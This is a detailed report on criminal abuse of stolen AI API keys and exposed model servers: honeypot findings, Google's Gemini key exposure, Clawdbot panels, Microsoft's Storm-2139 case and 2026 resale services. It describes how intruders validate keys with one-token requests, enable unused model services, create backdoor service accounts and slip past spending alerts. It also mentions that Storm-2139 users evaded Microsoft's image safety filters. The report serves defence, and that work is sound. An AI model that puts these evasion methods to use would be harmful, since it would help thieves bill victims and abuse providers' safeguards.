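An attacker doesn't need a key to use a server that has no access control. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, has no password by default. Its default settings allow connections only from the machine it runs on, but owners often change this so that other machines can use it, and some accidentally open it to the whole internet. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports that Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, lists nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers.

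Between December 2025 and January 2026, the company Pillar Security ran a honeypot that imitated badly configured AI servers. Cohen and Fogel (2026) report in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* that it recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. The title refers to one operation among the attackers, which Cohen and Fogel divide into three stages.

- **Scanning.** Bots search the internet for AI servers that anyone can reach. The operation also appears to use Shodan and Censys, a similar search engine.
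- **Validation.** Machines linked to a website called silver.inc test each server. They try dummy keys of the kind that programmers use during development, list the available models and judge the quality of the answers.
- **Resale.** silver.inc sells access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40–60%. It advertises on the chat services Discord and Telegram, and accepts cryptocurrency and PayPal. (A later section covers the economics of such businesses.)

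Pillar found that validation came two to eight hours after public scanning, on average. This is not directly comparable with Entro's 17 minutes, because Entro measured from when it published a key and Pillar measured from when a scanner visited. An owner who opens a server may have longer than eight hours if no scanner finds it that day, but has no way of knowing when one will.

Cohen and Fogel attribute the 35,000 sessions to several groups, not just this operation. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to files, databases and other tools. They found no confirmed link between that campaign and this operation. Their daily average of 972 sessions would produce 35,000 in 36 days, but they say the experiment lasted 40.

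Pillar's evidence is strongest for validation, which the honeypot recorded directly. The evidence for resale comes from silver.inc's website and its network connections. Cohen and Fogel do not report any request from a paying customer reaching the honeypot, which would have shown that the operation was selling access to the servers it had tested. Exposed Ollama servers alone would be a poor source for a reseller like this, since they mostly run open-weight models. To sell Claude or GPT models, it would also need keys or gateways.

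Validation is a good stage for a server's owner to interrupt the attack. Dummy keys work only where nobody has set a real one, so setting a real key blocks the validator before it can list the server's models. Pillar also recommends an alert for attempts to use dummy keys. Neither measure does much to stop resellers, who can move on to the next server in the search results.

Other honeypots confirm that this kind of testing is routine. Between February and June 2026, Zenity Labs recorded about 60,000 requests from only 235 addresses that did little more than check whether a model was answering, often just by greeting it. One address tried 31 models on a honeypot imitating the gateway LiteLLM, sending about 23,000 requests and switching among 40 keys, some of them well-known defaults. GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning of the internet, recorded 91,403 attack sessions on Ollama honeypots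 between October 2025 and January 2026. At least one of the two campaigns behind these sessions was trying to make the servers connect to machines the attackers controlled, rather than run a model.

These totals are a poor measure of how many attackers there are. Elzer and colleagues ran four Ollama honeypots for 84 days in the summer of 2026 and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. The median address sent two or three requests to a honeypot, while one address sent 63,690, more than a fifth of the total. About 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four honeypots. That could mean many small groups are searching, or a few large ones are spreading their work over many addresses.

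Some of the visitors may also be harmless. Zenity Labs notes that security researchers send the same probes, but argues that the volume points to a malicious campaign and that nine of the ten busiest addresses were already on lists of suspicious or malicious ones. A busy research scanner can end up on such a list too, so the figures are a safer guide to how soon strangers will find a server than to how many will misuse it.

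### Google keys that became secret after publication

The AWS keys leaked in the experiments were secret from the start, but Google Cloud told developers for more than a decade that some of its keys were not secret. For example, a website that showed a Google map had a key in its public code, where anyone could read it. Google used the key to identify which customer to bill.

Google then let the same type of key give access to Gemini, its family of AI models. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, describes how a harmless key could become dangerous without anyone touching it:

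1. A developer creates a key for a map and publishes it on a website. By default, the key works for every service that is switched on in the same project, Google's term for a group of resources that are managed together.
2. Months or years later, a colleague switches on Gemini in that project, perhaps to try out an idea.
3. The map key now works for Gemini. Google sends no warning to the developer who published it.

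A stranger who copied the key could run models at the owner's expense, use up the quota and reach files that the owner had uploaded to Gemini. Leon's employer, Truffle Security, searched a November 2025 archive of public web pages and found 2,863 live keys with this problem. Their owners included banks, security companies and Google. One of Google's keys had been on a product's website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini service existed. Truffle Security confirmed that this key worked by using it to request a list of models.

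The critical stage was a change of settings inside the customer's own account, made by someone who may not have known that the map key existed. The usual advice to look for leaked secrets before publishing code would not have helped, because the key was not yet a secret when the code was published, and there was no theft to detect. The customer could have prevented the problem by restricting the map key to maps or by using a separate project for Gemini. But Google was in the best position to interrupt it, because it could see which keys were old and when Gemini was switched on.

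Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025, and four days later Google replied that the keys were behaving as intended. Google reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December, after Truffle Security showed it examples from Google's own websites. By 12 December it had begun to block the exposed keys from Gemini, and it later classified the problem as privilege escalation, meaning that a key had gained access it was not supposed to have. In early February 2026, Google was still working on the underlying cause. Its published plans were to make new keys from AI Studio, its site for Gemini developers, work only with Gemini by default, to block leaked keys, and to notify their owners.

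Truffle Security did not measure how many of the 2,863 keys had been abused, and it could not easily have done so, because only Google and the keys' owners can see the requests. The count also leaves out keys in places the archive did not cover, such as Android apps, where Fishbein found the three live Gemini keys months after Google had started blocking.

### Clawdbot's control panels

Clawdbot, since renamed OpenClaw, is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps. Many owners gave it an Anthropic API key so it could use Claude as its model. It stored the key in plain text in a settings file and displayed that file in a web-based control panel.

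On 25 January 2026, a security researcher used Shodan to find hundreds of the AI assistant's control panels on the public internet, although the panels were meant for their owners' use (MITRE, 2026, ATLAS case AML.CS0048). Some owners had misconfigured a proxy, which let the researcher get past the login. The settings files contained Anthropic keys and credentials for Telegram, Slack and Signal. The researcher could also give the assistant instructions, and on at least one machine the assistant ran commands with full administrator rights.

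The number of vulnerable panels is uncertain. *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports hundreds of live panels that anyone could reach. But Vectra AI's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* warns that a search engine can recognise a panel even when its login works properly. The reported count is therefore an upper limit on how many of those panels were leaking keys.

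MITRE's entry has ten steps. The last three describe what the researcher could have done, such as copying private conversations or sending messages in the owner's name. Someone who only wanted to use Claude would have had everything they needed after the third step, when the keys became readable. But MITRE does not list running Claude at the owner's expense among the possible harms, which is much the same gap as in the Laravel entry.

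An owner might easily have missed the theft, because the assistant would have gone on working normally and the key was never in a public GitHub file where a scanner might have found it. The first sign could have been a higher bill from Anthropic. Closing the panel would have kept out later visitors but would not have disabled keys already copied, so the owner also had to revoke the keys and the credentials for the messaging apps.

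### What honeypots cannot show

Honeypots measure how quickly attackers find a key or server that researchers have planted where attackers are known to look. They can't measure what share of real leaks is abused. Researchers would need a sample of real leaks and would need to know what happened to each one, which usually only the provider and the owner can see.

Fishbein's survey of exposed servers offers a rare, partial estimate of how many had been attacked. Among servers running LocalAI, another program for hosting models, 14 contained models with names that an automated attack tool appeared to have left behind, about 21% of the LocalAI servers open to anyone. The figure may be too low, because a careful attacker would have deleted the traces. But the traces show only that somebody had tested a way to run code on the server, not that anybody used its models afterwards.

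The design of a honeypot also affects which visitors stay. Elzer and colleagues' honeypot gave prepared answers instead of running a model, so visitors who wanted real work done had little reason to return. Permiso's account ran real models, so it could show what people did with them, but its record, like Sysdig's, leaves out thieves who avoid accounts with prompt logging.

The evidence on exposed keys and servers does not cover targeted attacks. Someone who wants access to a particular company's models, or to a model that the public cannot use, has no interest in an unknown key on GitHub. They might deceive an employee, break into the company's gateway or use a contractor's account. Because the credential never appears in public, AWS's scanners cannot find it and the owner gets no email on the first day.

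## Storm-2139: the network Microsoft took to court over Azure OpenAI

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network of people who used stolen API keys to make sexual images of celebrities. They ran the image generator DALL-E on the Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. The keys probably leaked in public places, like those in the honeypot experiments, but this time Microsoft sued the thieves as well as revoking the keys. Most of what is known is Microsoft's side of the case, taken from its filings and statements.

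### How the network got its keys and divided the work

According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), it is unknown exactly how the defendants got all the keys, but they appear to have stolen them systematically from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The complaint lists published code and data breaches as common ways to get keys. At least one defendant had a history on a website where people trade breached data.

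Microsoft's public statements are firmer. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), which its Digital Crimes Unit published on the day it filed the amended complaint, says the network used credentials "scraped from public sources". In May 2025, Microsoft added that customers had left the keys exposed on a public platform, which it did not name. Most of the keys therefore probably came from public exposure, though some may have come from a breach.

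The Digital Crimes Unit divides the network into three groups:

- Creators built the tools. One of them, who lives in Illinois, had access to the code of the OAI Reverse Proxy, the program that turned up in the Laravel case. Another, known as CG-dot, adapted it for Google's cloud and had what appeared to be stolen Google keys.
- Providers modified the tools and supplied them to users, often with several levels of service and payment.
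- Users made the images.

The groups overlapped. A defendant known as Fiz, who appears to live in Iran, controlled the web page and source code for a program called de3u, but the unit's diagram of the network lists Fiz as a provider.

A user described an image in de3u's simple form, which required no programming. De3u sent the request to a reverse proxy, which passed it to Azure using a stolen key. The proxy then saved the image on a rented AWS machine in Virginia and logged the prompt.

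The network made thousands of harmful images this way, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented and misogynistic, violent or hateful images. Its users also got around Microsoft's safety filters. Slides on the website of NCSL, an association of American state legislatures, list children among the people targeted. According to the slides, which appear to be Microsoft's, the company reported abusive images and prompts to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

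Three of the seven users in the amended complaint don't appear to have generated anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. They were still using models without permission, but a system that detects only forbidden content would have missed them.

### Where the owners and Microsoft could have acted

The table divides the case into five stages. The tools could have come before the keys, since the proxy software already existed and anyone could copy it.

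| Stage | What the network did | What a key's owner could do | What Microsoft could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting keys | Took keys from public places and perhaps from breaches | Keep keys out of published files, or use credentials that expire | Search public sites for customers' keys and revoke them |
| Building tools | Wrote de3u and adapted the proxy | Nothing | Ask the sites that host the code to remove it |
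| Supplying access | Loaded keys onto proxies and found users | Accept requests only from known addresses | Watch the forums where people share stolen keys |
| Making images | Sent prompts through the proxies | Notice unfamiliar use and replace the key | Detect forbidden content or suspicious traffic, then revoke the key |
| Distributing images | Passed the images on | Nothing | Trace the images and report them |

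An owner could first have prevented misuse before anyone stole the key, when a programmer was about to publish it. After that, the owner had to notice the misuse, which may have been difficult. Microsoft's complaint claims damages for at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, and the NCSL slides say that Microsoft replaced 379 compromised keys. If each act produced one image and the network spread them evenly across the keys, each owner would have paid for about seven images, too few to set off most spending alerts. The real total was probably higher and the spread uneven, and the complaint says the misuse drained customers' balances, but many owners may still have seen nothing unusual on their bills.

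Microsoft's first chance to act came when the keys became public. If it had searched for exposed keys, as AWS was already doing on GitHub, it could have revoked them before anyone used them to make images.

Microsoft stepped in at the fourth stage. On a Friday afternoon in July 2024, its AI incident team learned that someone was using a customer's stolen key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The team revoked the key, but Microsoft says more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. The complaint dates the misuse from 26 July, also a Friday, so this may be only the day Microsoft noticed it. According to the complaint, the defendants had begun working together earlier, and nobody has published an estimate of how many images they had made by then.

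Azure's usual procedure for abuse works poorly against stolen keys. Software flags suspicious prompts and images, authorised staff may review them, and Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access. When a thief has the key, that email goes to the victim and may be their first warning, but the thief can keep making images until somebody replaces the key. Azure lets some approved customers switch this monitoring off. It then stores none of their prompts, and a thief with one of their keys would be harder to detect.

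Microsoft's later changes suggest that it saw gaps at several stages. The NCSL slides list new security alerts, more internal detection of fraud and abuse, better monitoring of social media and a new requirement on API keys in Microsoft's software development process.

### Static keys, short-lived tokens and network restrictions

An Azure API key is a static credential, which works until the owner replaces it. Customers can instead use Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. The customer's program proves its identity to Entra ID and receives a token, which usually expires after about an hour and is then useless to a thief.

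In its complaint, Microsoft quotes its own advice to use Entra ID for programs in production, or else to monitor who has access to keys and replace them regularly. One quoted passage warns about unauthorised use of "your search service", so it was evidently written for a different product. According to the complaint, keys are the default for most Azure services. Changing the default would probably protect more customers than advice would, because customers who publish their keys by mistake are unlikely to read security guidance closely.

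Tokens are also vulnerable, because a program may use a stored secret to prove its identity, and that secret can leak. Anyone who has the secret can request a new token when the old one expires. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attacker who took over two application identities in a victim's Azure account. The secret for one of them had appeared in a public GitHub post, although Microsoft could not confirm that the attacker found it there. The attacker used one identity for more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations in 35 minutes, well within the life of a typical token.

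Azure can issue tokens to programs running on its own machines, so they don't need a stored secret. But an intruder on one of those machines may also be able to request a token. A group called Storm-2949 tried to do this, according to *攻撃者はEntra IDから本番Azureへどう到達した？* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT.

With a network restriction, the owner lists the addresses from which Azure should accept requests, and Azure refuses requests from any other address, even those with a valid key. Storm-2139 sent its requests through its own proxies, so this would have blocked them without any change to the customer's program. The restriction is less practical when the program connects from many changing addresses, for example when it runs on employees' laptops.

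Storm-2949 also got past a network restriction. It took over an account with broad administrative powers and used it to change the firewall rules on a victim's database to let itself in. It then copied the data and deleted the new rules. An Azure OpenAI key does not give its holder such powers. According to the complaint, keys authorise content requests, while customers manage their resources through a separate interface. A thief with only the key therefore could not have lifted the restriction.

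### The lawsuit and the seizure

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. It relied on laws against computer intrusion, evading copyright protection and racketeering, among others. It could also bring a trademark claim, because Azure puts Microsoft's trademark in the hidden data of each image it generates, and the defendants were distributing such images.

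A civil court can give orders to the American companies that someone in Iran relies on, although it cannot imprison anyone and has little direct power over that person. According to the complaint, the organisations in charge of .org and .net addresses are based in Virginia, as was the AWS machine that held the images. The court could therefore interrupt the network's operations even though most of the known operators lived abroad.

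The legal action then went through several steps:

1. The court kept the case sealed at first, so the defendants had no public warning.
2. A temporary restraining order let Microsoft seize aitism.net, a website that formed part of the proxy network. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft redirected the site's traffic to its own server for analysis. The court also let it demand evidence earlier than usual.
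3. The filings became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The court also granted a preliminary injunction, which keeps restrictions in force while a case continues.
4. On 27 February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It withheld the names of two people in the United States to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases.

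Microsoft had revoked keys throughout the summer, which seems to have ended the Azure misuse that the complaint describes in detail. The complaint says that the defendants used Azure until at least September 2024 and would have continued if Microsoft had not replaced the stolen keys. The last specific date it gives is 17 September, 53 days after the first and 93 days before the lawsuit. The suit came too late to stop those requests, so its value was in preventing later misuse.

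The complaint also alleges that the scheme continued until at least January 2025, but it has a placeholder for the day and gives no details. Some of that activity may have involved other companies' models, since teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* reports evidence that the network also targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS and Google. Microsoft could not revoke those companies' keys.

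### What the suit did to the network

The publicity turned members against each other. They speculated about which of them Microsoft was suing, and someone anonymously posted what they claimed was Fiz's real name. Some members posted the personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft's statement shows that others emailed those lawyers to blame fellow members. In an email dated 11 January 2025, the day after the filings became public, the sender accused a member called Drago of using and selling Azure access.

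Another email described a website and chat server selling Azure keys, and a proxy with more than 3,500 users. Microsoft treats such messages as a sign the suit was working, but this one also suggests stolen access was still on sale. The sender may have had a grudge, since the email accused the proxy's operators of stealing keys and lying about where they came from. Microsoft does not say whether it confirmed the number of users.

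The seizure provided evidence that helped Microsoft identify the people behind the tools. Naming them produced more evidence, and in May 2025 the company was referring other people to law enforcement agencies. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, the Microsoft Digital Crimes Unit's list of its cases, says the action "severed the group's revenue streams" but gives no figures for the group's income before or after the seizure.

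The outcome of the case is unclear. Law360 lists no result, and by December 2026 Microsoft does not appear to have announced a judgment, a settlement or an arrest. The Digital Crimes Unit lists convictions or arrests in some of its other cases. In February 2026, for example, an Egyptian court gave members of a group that sold phishing kits prison sentences of two to three years, 15 months after Microsoft acted against the group.

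The case could end in a default judgment, which a court can grant when defendants never respond. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) ended an earlier Microsoft case by default judgment and added a permanent injunction. Damages would be hard to collect from most of the named defendants. A permanent injunction could be more useful if it let Microsoft seize replacement websites without starting a new case. Microsoft has such an arrangement, supervised by a court monitor, against several other groups, but does not mention one for Storm-2139.

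### Whether a takedown raises costs or only moves the business

Microsoft argues that takedowns make business harder for the whole criminal trade, including people it never identifies. Sellers must replace websites and find new customers, while buyers must wonder whether a seller's records will reach investigators. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) offers some support from a later case. Fox Tempest sold fraudulently obtained certificates that made malicious software look trustworthy. Microsoft had already been revoking the certificates, but the service survived until the company seized its website and shut down hundreds of its virtual machines. Criminals then complained of trouble getting access, which shows that the takedown caused inconvenience but not how long it lasted.

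The best measurement of a takedown's effect comes from Microsoft's action against a Vietnam-based group that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Microsoft says the action reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%. But the group violated the first injunction, and the law firm Cahill (2024) had to obtain a second one for Microsoft.

Microsoft has published no comparable figure for Storm-2139, such as the number of stolen Azure keys in use before and after the seizure. The consequences for the network's members are clearer. Several lost their anonymity, and the two identified in the United States faced possible criminal charges. Others considering the same business could see that Microsoft was prepared to name them.

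Those setbacks did not remove what the business needed. The proxy software was free and existed in several versions, so seizing one website could not eliminate it. One maintainer, who may have had nothing to do with Storm-2139, was still adding models to the software 11 days after the filings became public, and other sellers could use the update. In its complaint, Microsoft predicts that the defendants would probably resume if they obtained more stolen credentials. About a year after the seizure, silver.inc was openly advertising its discounted access.

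## Company cloud accounts drained by resale services, 2026

In 2026, several resale services like silver.inc ran on the cloud accounts of companies that intruders had broken into, and some of those companies received bills of up to $1 million.

Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, its incident response business, described these break-ins in *The Rise of LLMJacking* on 2 November 2026. The victims were financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. Some faced charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. Google's Jamie Collier told journalists in Warsaw that his team had seen only a few such incidents at the start of the year and was now watching an "ecosystem" form (Infor.pl, *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed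 LLMjackingiem*, 2026).

These figures describe the worst cases, because companies tend to call in Mandiant when the damage is large. Unit 42, the research and incident response team of Palo Alto Networks, and Okta, which sells login systems, also mention a bill of nearly $1 million. Neither they nor Google name the victim, so all three may be describing the same incident. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) also mentions a software architect who was billed $25,000 in April for usage he had not authorised.

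### Intruders and resellers

The business has split between one group that breaks into companies to steal credentials and another that resells access through a reverse proxy, which Google calls an LLM mixer and Unit 42 calls a transfer station. The proxy pools the stolen credentials, measures each customer's usage and selects the credential used to pay for each request. Many of the customers are developers looking for lower prices, and some live in countries where the providers do not sell.

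Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes one such service, Jet Night, which offers unlimited use for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google concludes that Jet Night can only make a profit with stolen keys. The price alone is weak evidence for this, because some cheap sellers use the free credits that cloud companies give to new customers, and others secretly send prompts to a worse model than the one advertised.

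But Google also has direct evidence. An intruder who supplied Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours, and the victim's bill came to nearly $1 million. Jet Night would have needed about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to pay that bill itself.

The intruders and the resale services are separate groups, so stopping one does not stop the other. If a company shuts out an intruder, the resale service can buy credentials from someone else, and if the service closes, the intruder can sell to another one. Collier said that criminals pay little for a private person's AI account but will pay for a company's.

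### How the intruders got in and stayed in

The intruders most often got in with a stolen cloud credential. Some used the key to a service account, an identity that a cloud customer creates for a program. A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 entered one company through a service account key that the company had misconfigured.

UNC6993 also stole session tokens, which browsers store so that users don't have to log in again. It ran a fake sign-up page for a group of AI users and tricked visitors into pasting in data that contained an active token. Malware can collect tokens in much larger numbers. Kirk examined data stolen from 5,871 infected computers and released on Telegram in August 2026, and found thousands of unexpired tokens for technology and AI companies, as well as dozens of working API keys.

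One of Google's main recommendations is to make staff log in with a physical security key. This protects the login page, but a thief with a stolen session token doesn't need to log in. Kirk recommends watching for tokens used on unfamiliar devices and ending those sessions. Okta sells a product that does this, but the advice is sound whoever supplies the software.

A cloud credential can be much more dangerous than an API key because, with broad permissions, it may let its holder create more keys, switch on services and change spending limits as well as request content. The Azure keys in the Storm-2139 case allowed little beyond requesting content. UNC6993 tried to create keys and switch on services in its victims' accounts, and the charges quickly passed $100,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. Another intruder used a flaw in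 the gateway LiteLLM to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials.

Other intruders created backdoor accounts and disguised one of them as an internal tool for reducing bills. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes a Mandiant case in which an intruder entered a company's Google Cloud account with a GitHub token that a developer had exposed by mistake. The intruder then created a service account with permission to edit the company's resources and copied out its key. Revoking the GitHub token would not have disabled that key, so the owner would also have had to find and remove the new account.

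Some intruders also tried to make their traffic look normal. One registered a web domain that resembled the name of a machine inside the victim's network, and used it to pass the company's AI access to a resale service called newapi.pro. An analyst skimming a log could easily mistake the traffic for the company's own. A rule that accepts requests only from the company's real network addresses would not be affected by the misleading name. But another intruder used stolen access to set up reverse proxies that anyone on the internet could reach. If such a proxy runs inside the victim's cloud account, its requests may come from an address that the rule allows.

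### Test requests that cost almost nothing

In the 2024 Laravel case, the thieves tested credentials with deliberately invalid requests, which left errors in the log. One group in Google's report collected keys from public GitHub files and tested them with valid requests. Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients* explains that the group limited the model's answer to a single token. Such a request succeeds, so it leaves no error in the log, and it costs too little to set off a spending alert.

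An alert based on the form of the request would be more likely to work, because few people ask a model for only one token. Monitoring software also sends tiny requests to check that a service is running, but the owner can tell these from an intruder's by where they come from and whether the key has been used from there before.

Tiny requests also occur after the resale has begun. The *2026 Threat Hunting Report* from the security company CrowdStrike describes a May 2026 case with two kinds of traffic on one stolen credential. Most requests varied widely in length and went to many models in many regions, as expected from a resale service with many customers. The others contained one or a few tokens and went mainly to one large model in one region. CrowdStrike believes the intruder was checking that the access still worked. Either pattern would be unusual for a company that runs one application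 on one model.

### Switching on a service that the company did not use

In several of Mandiant's incidents, the intruder switched on AI services that the company had switched off. A company with a cloud account and a leaked credential can therefore get a large bill for AI models even if it has never used any.

The CrowdStrike case shows the sequence most clearly:

1. The intruder had a long-lived access key. They looked up which account it belonged to and tested its permissions without changing anything.
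2. They tried to run models and received errors. One error said that the customer had not yet submitted a required form explaining what it wanted the models for.
3. They used the key to create a temporary session, and gave it a name that made it look like an ordinary person's login.
4. They submitted the form, probably through the cloud company's website.
5. They sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, until the service began to refuse them because there were too many.

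CrowdStrike does not name the cloud service, but the calls it lists are those of Amazon Bedrock. It describes the temporary session as elevated access, yet says the session had the same permissions as the stolen identity. The owner had therefore already given that identity every permission the attack required. If the identity's policy had forbidden it to submit the form or run models, the attack would have ended at the second step, unless the intruder could also change the policy.

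The customer's administrator is best placed to block this stage. Google recommends blocking AI services for every account that does not need them. The administrator should set the block at the organisation level, because an intruder who controls one account could remove a block set inside it.

The provider could also act here, by emailing the account's owner and waiting a day before switching the models on, or by starting new users with a low limit. The existing form didn't stop the intruder, who filled it in as the thieves in Permiso's 2024 experiment had done. Either measure would annoy honest customers who want to begin work at once. Google, which sells cloud services itself, published a report whose recommendations, as listed by Infor.pl, are all for customers to carry out.

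Switching on a service leaves clear traces. On Bedrock, the log shows failed attempts to run a model, then a PutUseCaseForModelAccess call, which submits the form, and then successful requests. On Google Cloud, the owner would look for a newly enabled AI service in a project that never had one, especially if new keys or service accounts appear around the same time. Companies rarely switch on new AI services, and someone in the company should know when they do, so an alert would produce few false alarms. Google advises treating any unauthorised activation as a critical security event.

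Unlike a block set in advance, an alert still depends on somebody reacting in time. In Permiso's experiment, the owner would have had weeks to respond. In the intrusion CrowdStrike describes, a person had two minutes once the requests began, though CrowdStrike does not say how long the intruder waited between submitting the form and sending them.

Blocking activation does not protect a company that already uses the models, because they are already switched on. It also does not protect customers who buy directly from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, where a stolen API key can usually run models straight away. As more companies adopt AI, fewer will be able to block activation across their whole organisation, but a large company can still block it for departments and projects that do not need models.

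### What each minute costs

The Jet Night figures give an estimate of what a delay costs. If the bill was $1 million for eight hours, the victim lost about $125,000 an hour, or $2,100 a minute. The table assumes that the intruder sent requests at a constant rate.

| Owner cuts off access after | Calls already made | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 2,100 | $4,200 |
| 15 minutes | 15,600 | $31,000 |
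| 1 hour | 62,500 | $125,000 |
| 4 hours | 250,000 | $500,000 |
| 8 hours | 500,000 | $1 million |

At a constant rate of spending, an owner who reacted within 15 minutes would have avoided about 97% of the loss, but the real rate probably varied. The first 15 minutes cost less than $31,000 if the resale service moved its customers onto the stolen keys gradually, and more if it moved them all at once and the keys soon reached their limits.

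TechRadar writes that costs can reach six digits in six minutes. At Jet Night's average rate, costs would take 48 minutes to reach $100,000, so reaching it in six would require an attack eight times as fast.

The CrowdStrike intruder sent requests much faster, with nearly 200,000 in two minutes, or about 100,000 a minute, compared with about 1,000 a minute in the Jet Night case. An owner who cut off access after 15 minutes would have achieved almost nothing, since the service had by then been refusing most requests for 13 minutes. This automatic throttling was the only interruption in these cases known to have worked within minutes. It did not revoke the credential, so the intruder could have continued at a slower pace.

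The number of requests does not reliably predict the bill, because the cost per call varies widely. Each call in the Jet Night case cost about $2. Unit 42 says that a transfer station can make tens of millions of calls a day and cause hundreds of thousands of dollars in charges. If the figures were 20 million calls and $400,000, each call would cost two cents. The 200,000 requests in CrowdStrike's case would have cost $4,000 at the lower price and $400,000 at the higher one. Some of those requests failed, and CrowdStrike does not report the bill.

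### Spending caps, alerts and late bills

The victims' losses grew so large partly because nothing stopped the spending automatically. Unit 42 explains that many providers do not limit how many tokens a customer can use, because customers do not want their work to stop when they need more than they expected. The provider bills for usage afterwards, so the thief may have finished by the time the bill arrives.

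Account owners have three main ways to control spending. A spending alert warns them when costs pass a set level or differ sharply from the usual pattern, but it does not stop the requests. A spending cap stops them, and a rate limit, such as a maximum number of tokens per minute, slows them down.

A cap works only as fast as the figures behind it. Suppose a company normally spends $1,000 a day on models and sets a cap of $3,000. At Jet Night's rate, a thief would reach $3,000 in less than a minute and a half. If the provider knows the cost immediately, the company loses $3,000. If the cost figures are an hour old, the thief can spend another $125,000 before the cap takes effect:

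loss = cap + (rate of spending × delay) = $3,000 + ($125,000 × 1) = $128,000.

With a four-hour delay, the loss is $503,000. The size of the cap hardly matters in either case, because almost all of the loss occurs during the delay. A rate limit avoids this problem, since the provider can count tokens or requests as they arrive. If the same company limited its usage to about $10 a minute, eight hours of theft would cost at most $4,800.

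Caps can also block legitimate work. If the company's busiest days cost $4,000, a cap of $3,000 would cut off its own staff and customers on those days. A cap also stops the company's own chatbot during an attack, which may be worse than a few thousand dollars in charges if customers depend on it.

A generous cap avoids most of this trouble. If the provider's figures are up to date, a cap of $10,000 a day would be ample for the busiest days and still prevent 99% of a $1 million loss. Google also recommends separate keys for different models and purposes, so that the key for a simple tool cannot run the most expensive models. If each key has its own limit, a theft interrupts only one application.

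An intruder with enough permissions can remove these controls. Unit 42 found that attackers use stolen developer accounts to lift billing limits and turn off alerts and logs. Another intruder in Google's report tracked the victim's rising costs on the billing page and kept creating and deleting service accounts to get around rate limits. A limit on the whole project, rather than on each service account, might have stopped this. The people who run models should not also be able to change the limits on them.

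Alerts and caps are much less useful against a thief who spends slowly. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Sysdig's Crystal Morin says that an attacker who uses few tokens may go unnoticed, while one who uses two billion a day will cause a visible spike. In the example above, a thief who spent $50 a day would add 5% to the company's costs, which is well within normal variation, and would cost it about $18,000 over a year.

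Unit 42 says that victims have very little recourse to get their money back. AWS bailed out the small customer who used it mainly for email, but a company that relies on its provider's generosity takes a considerable risk.

### When the bill is the smaller problem

Some thieves use stolen keys to hide their identity as well as to get free use of a model. The provider sees the victim's name on the account, so banning it for misuse punishes the victim, and the attacker can carry on with another key. Kirk points out that stolen AI access also makes an attack much harder for investigators to trace.

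Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case of this kind. The attackers were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding money not to publish it. During several break-ins, they stole their targets' AI API keys from companies that supplied the targets with software. Over about three weeks, they used one of the keys to break into a French retail chain, test the defences of an identity verification company, and continue an attack on a non-profit organisation they had already entered. One of them also used it to work on an online shop for stolen payment cards.

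These attacks depended on stolen credentials from the start. One of the affiliates had built a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for secrets. The credentials it found, along with stolen GitHub tokens, gave access in most of the confirmed break-ins linked to that person. Anthropic also mentions a politically motivated attacker who used stolen API keys in a campaign against several organisations.

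The key in the ShinyHunters case was used for about 60 times as long as the keys in the Jet Night case. Its owner may have lost much less money, but other organisations were harmed. A spending cap would probably not have stopped the misuse, because a small group of attackers may use no more tokens than an ordinary team of programmers. The provider was better placed to detect it, since it could examine what the requests were for. The owner could have made the key useless to the attackers by restricting it to requests from the owner's network.

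Criminals have also begun to sell tools that run on stolen API keys. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* reports that the security company Bitsight found one, MONST3R-AI, on a restricted criminal forum. The tool uses OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models to look for weaknesses in other organisations' computers. The buyer supplies the keys and a list of targets, and sets a spending limit, which might also keep the charges low enough that the keys' owners don't notice.

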